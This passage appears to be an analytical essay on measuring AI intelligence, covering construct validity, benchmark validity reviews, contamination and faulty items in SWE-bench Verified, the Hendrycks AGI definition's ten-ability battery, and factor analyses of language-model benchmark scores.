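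Some researchers want to write separate IQ tests for AI systems, with questions that are harder for machines. Chen objects that a score of 130 would then mean different things for a person and a machine, which would defeat the purpose of comparing them.

Boring could reply that tests measure the same thing to the extent that their scores correlate. But a correlation found in people may not hold for programs like those that matched human IQ scores in 2003.

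### Construct validity

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how a test could fail to measure what it is meant to measure. They called an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the question of construct validity arises whenever a test is supposed to measure a quality "which is not 'operationally defined'". Under Boring's definition, read literally, the question never arises, because intelligence is whatever the test measures.

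To check a test, researchers write down how the construct should relate to other things and see whether the scores show those relationships. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes the first four kinds of evidence in the table, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) mentions the last. The examples concern a maze test meant to measure how well people find their way around.

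| Evidence | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole attribute? | The test includes mazes with loops as well as mazes without |
| Criterion | Do the scores predict a result outside the test? | High scorers rarely get lost in a new city |
| Convergent | Do the scores correlate with related measures? | High scorers also read maps well |
| Discriminant | Are the scores independent of unrelated things? | Fast walkers do no better than slow ones |
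| Response process | Do people solve the items in the way the test assumes? | They remember where they have been instead of following a wall |

The maze-walker Follower would do well on a test containing only mazes without loops, but it would fail the last check because it has no memory.

Reynolds adds that evidence supports a particular claim about a score, so the same test can be valid for one claim and not for another. A language model that does well on a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text it is given, or at recognising questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the score equally well, and more questions of the same type won't separate them. But they lead to very different predictions about how well the model would find current cases and write a memo for a lawyer. Companies advertised that the design of some legal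 research tools prevented made-up answers, but researchers who tested the tools found made-up answers to more than 17% of queries.

### How many AI benchmarks show that they are valid?

Andrew Bean and colleagues looked for such evidence in AI research in 2025. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded how the designers defined and justified what they were measuring. Branford and Kraft report that more than half of the benchmarks had no definition of the ability being tested or relied on a contested one. Slightly fewer than half had no argument or data showing that they measured that ability.

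Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are therefore largely useless. The review doesn't quite show this, because a benchmark can measure something well even if its designers never checked that it does. But without that check, readers often can't tell a good benchmark from a bad one.

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that better checking would not be enough to fix benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. Every benchmark consists of specific tasks that people chose, so in their view no finite collection can stand for ability in general. They compared such benchmarks to a *Sesame Street* picture book's museum, which claims to contain everything in the whole wide world.

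This argument needs some care, since a finite sample can support a claim about an infinite class. A machine's results on twenty randomly drawn mazes can predict fairly well how it will do on other mazes drawn the same way. General ability is different because nobody has specified the class of problems to sample from. Someone who specified one could sample from it, but would then have to defend the choice of class.

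### Chasing scores, leaked questions and faulty answers

Even a valid test can stop working once people care about the result. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. For example, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version of a model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in coding, and another version does the reverse. A company that reports the better result on each test can claim 80% on both, although each version averages only 70%.

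A model may also have been trained on the test questions, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and for some time it was the most prominent test of how well AI models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Outsiders usually can't check this, because companies don't publish their training data. For instance, OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and used it to advertise o3. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, disclosed the funding until o3 came out. They don't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers of the scores had to trust that it hadn't.

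Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that contamination is a symptom of a deeper problem: any test of what a system can currently do mixes its capacity with its exposure. Nobody considers an adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject they have never studied, and a model that fails a benchmark may likewise only have lacked the material. Most benchmarks do mix the two, but to different degrees. For example, a game with unfamiliar rules and no instructions depends much less on exposure than a history exam does.

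Finally, the questions may be faulty. OpenAI's audit examined the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions, even though human reviewers had approved every problem. A programmer who fixed every bug properly might score no more than about 84%. A model that scored higher would have to match details that the problem didn't ask for, which is easier if it has seen the accepted answer. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but it also helped to create this one.

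Faulty items can help a solver too. Caban describes a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. If the right response is to refuse a refund, for example, an agent that does nothing will leave the records as they should be.

Boring's remedy was to combine many tests so that their peculiarities cancel out. This works for unrelated errors, such as a badly worded question in one test and an unfair time limit in another, but not for an error that affects every test. If a model was trained on questions from all of them, adding the scores makes the result look more reliable without removing the error.

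### A definition with ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to define general intelligence by a battery of tests. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It identifies those abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow groups according to how test scores correlate. It adapts its tests from ones psychologists give to people.

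The battery covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system has to score 100% to count as an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
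| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall what someone discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses of a pencil, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
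| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid tying the definition to one fixed test. They specify the kinds of task, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to train for the test or leak the questions, but it also makes the result less exact, because two assessors who choose different questions may get different totals for the same system.

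### Do the weights matter?

Weighting the broad abilities equally gives some of the narrower ones strange weights. Planning is worth 1%, the same as keeping a beat, while the quality of a system's voice is worth 3%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should add up the scores this way. A system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for storing memories would still gain nine points from its speed, but Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain new information is generally intelligent.

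*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If the total were instead the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, because neither can store long-term memories. The 30 points of apparent progress between them would disappear without any change to the models.

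However, these objections don't affect what counts as an AGI. Under any weighting, a system scores 100% if and only if it gets full marks on every part with a nonzero weight. The weights determine only how close GPT-5 seems to be, so they matter to someone who reads its 57% as "more than halfway to AGI" rather than just as "not an AGI".

The choice of abilities affects the threshold. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds a score from the same theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system that reasons perfectly but can't control a body would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors, so the same system could score 100% on their battery.

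Few people would get full marks on all ten abilities, even though Hendrycks and colleagues chose ones that well-educated people often have. A deaf professor would fail, for example. If 90% of well-educated adults could get full marks on each ability, and the abilities were unrelated, only about 35% would get full marks on all ten. The true figure would be higher because human abilities are correlated.

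### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Aguilera Briones praises the battery for its breadth and for stating clearly whom it compares machines with. But the tests are trusted because they work on people, which doesn't show that they measure the same abilities in machines. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind, while a language model has the whole list in its input as text. GPT-4's full marks for working memory with text may therefore be weak evidence of the ability that the test measures in humans.

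Judging whether a system has long-term memory depends on a similar choice. Many AI systems save notes to a file and look them up later, which Reynolds regards as faking the ability. A person who keeps a diary also remembers things this way, though a psychologist would not allow the diary in a memory test. Whether to allow such notes is part of the resource budget, and the rules for human tests cover only humans.

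Aguilera Briones also compares this battery with ARC-AGI and with a Google DeepMind scheme that ranks systems by how well and how widely they perform. Aguilera Briones argues that these "are three quantities" rather than three estimates of one, which resembles Carnap's conclusion about probability. A system might match educated adults on many separate tasks, and so count as an AGI to someone who cares about performance, yet fail the battery because it can't form memories. More test results won't settle the disagreement over whether it is an AGI. Aguilera Briones made all these assessments alone and acknowledges that independent raters still need to try the method.

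### What tests are good for

These problems don't show that people would argue about AI more sensibly without tests. Aguilera Briones, who otherwise criticizes tests, writes that "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". Someone who calls a machine "truly intelligent" without naming a test can't be shown to be wrong, whereas anyone who claims that GPT-5 matches an educated adult has to explain its 0% score for storing memories. A user who chatted with the model for an hour could easily miss that weakness, because it shows only the next day.

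Testing can also correct psychologists' estimates. Before the First World War, they thought that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about 16. Boring recounts that the army's much larger testing programme lowered the figure to about 14. The new figure was an improvement, but the public was alarmed to learn that it was "a nation of fourteen-year-olds". The alarm came from treating the score as a description of the whole mind. The tests had shown only that the one capacity they measured stops growing in adolescence, as height does soon afterwards. People go on gaining skill and knowledge for decades.

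### Is there a general factor in AI scores?

Boring wanted to use correlations to learn how far the meaning of a test score extends, and researchers have begun to collect them for AI. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, a larger share than *g* usually accounts for in people. They preferred to call the factor general achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly seemed to measure what the models had learned.

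*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the entries were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variance.

Much of this could be due to the passing of time. Among children of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow. Newer models likewise do better at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore estimated how much each score rises with a model's release date and analysed what was left. All ten correlations were still positive, and the factor still accounted for 77%. So a model that does better than others of its time on one of these tests tends to do better on the rest.

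The "fall" in the title is less certain. The factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks companies had begun to specialise. However, each figure comes from only seven models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when models approach full marks, the small differences that remain are more likely to be noise. Krakauer also suggests that a second factor appeared when reasoning models arrived, but he had only four models from that period and accepts that he can't confirm it.

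Krakauer also reports that after he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and he takes this as a sign that improving one ability in a model weakens another. But the method produces negative correlations by itself. If a teacher subtracts each student's average from their marks, a student who is above that average in one subject has to be below it in another. With five tests that depend about equally on the general factor, the remaining correlations must average roughly −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The differences between pairs of tests are more informative: competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

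Such a common factor justifies using a few benchmarks to predict how a similar model will do on similar benchmarks. It doesn't show that the models share a single mechanism of intelligence, any more than *g* shows this for people. Language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, and companies work to improve the same well-known scores. Any of these could make the scores rise together. The factor also depends on which systems are in the sample. Deep Blue would score at the top in chess and at the bottom in everything else, and adding enough programs like it to the sample would make the factor much weaker.

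Correlations also can't reveal an ability that every system lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% for storing long-term memories. If every model scored 0%, the test would have no variance, so it couldn't correlate with anything and researchers would have to leave it out of the analysis. The other tests could then show an almost perfect general factor even though none of the systems could store long-term memories.
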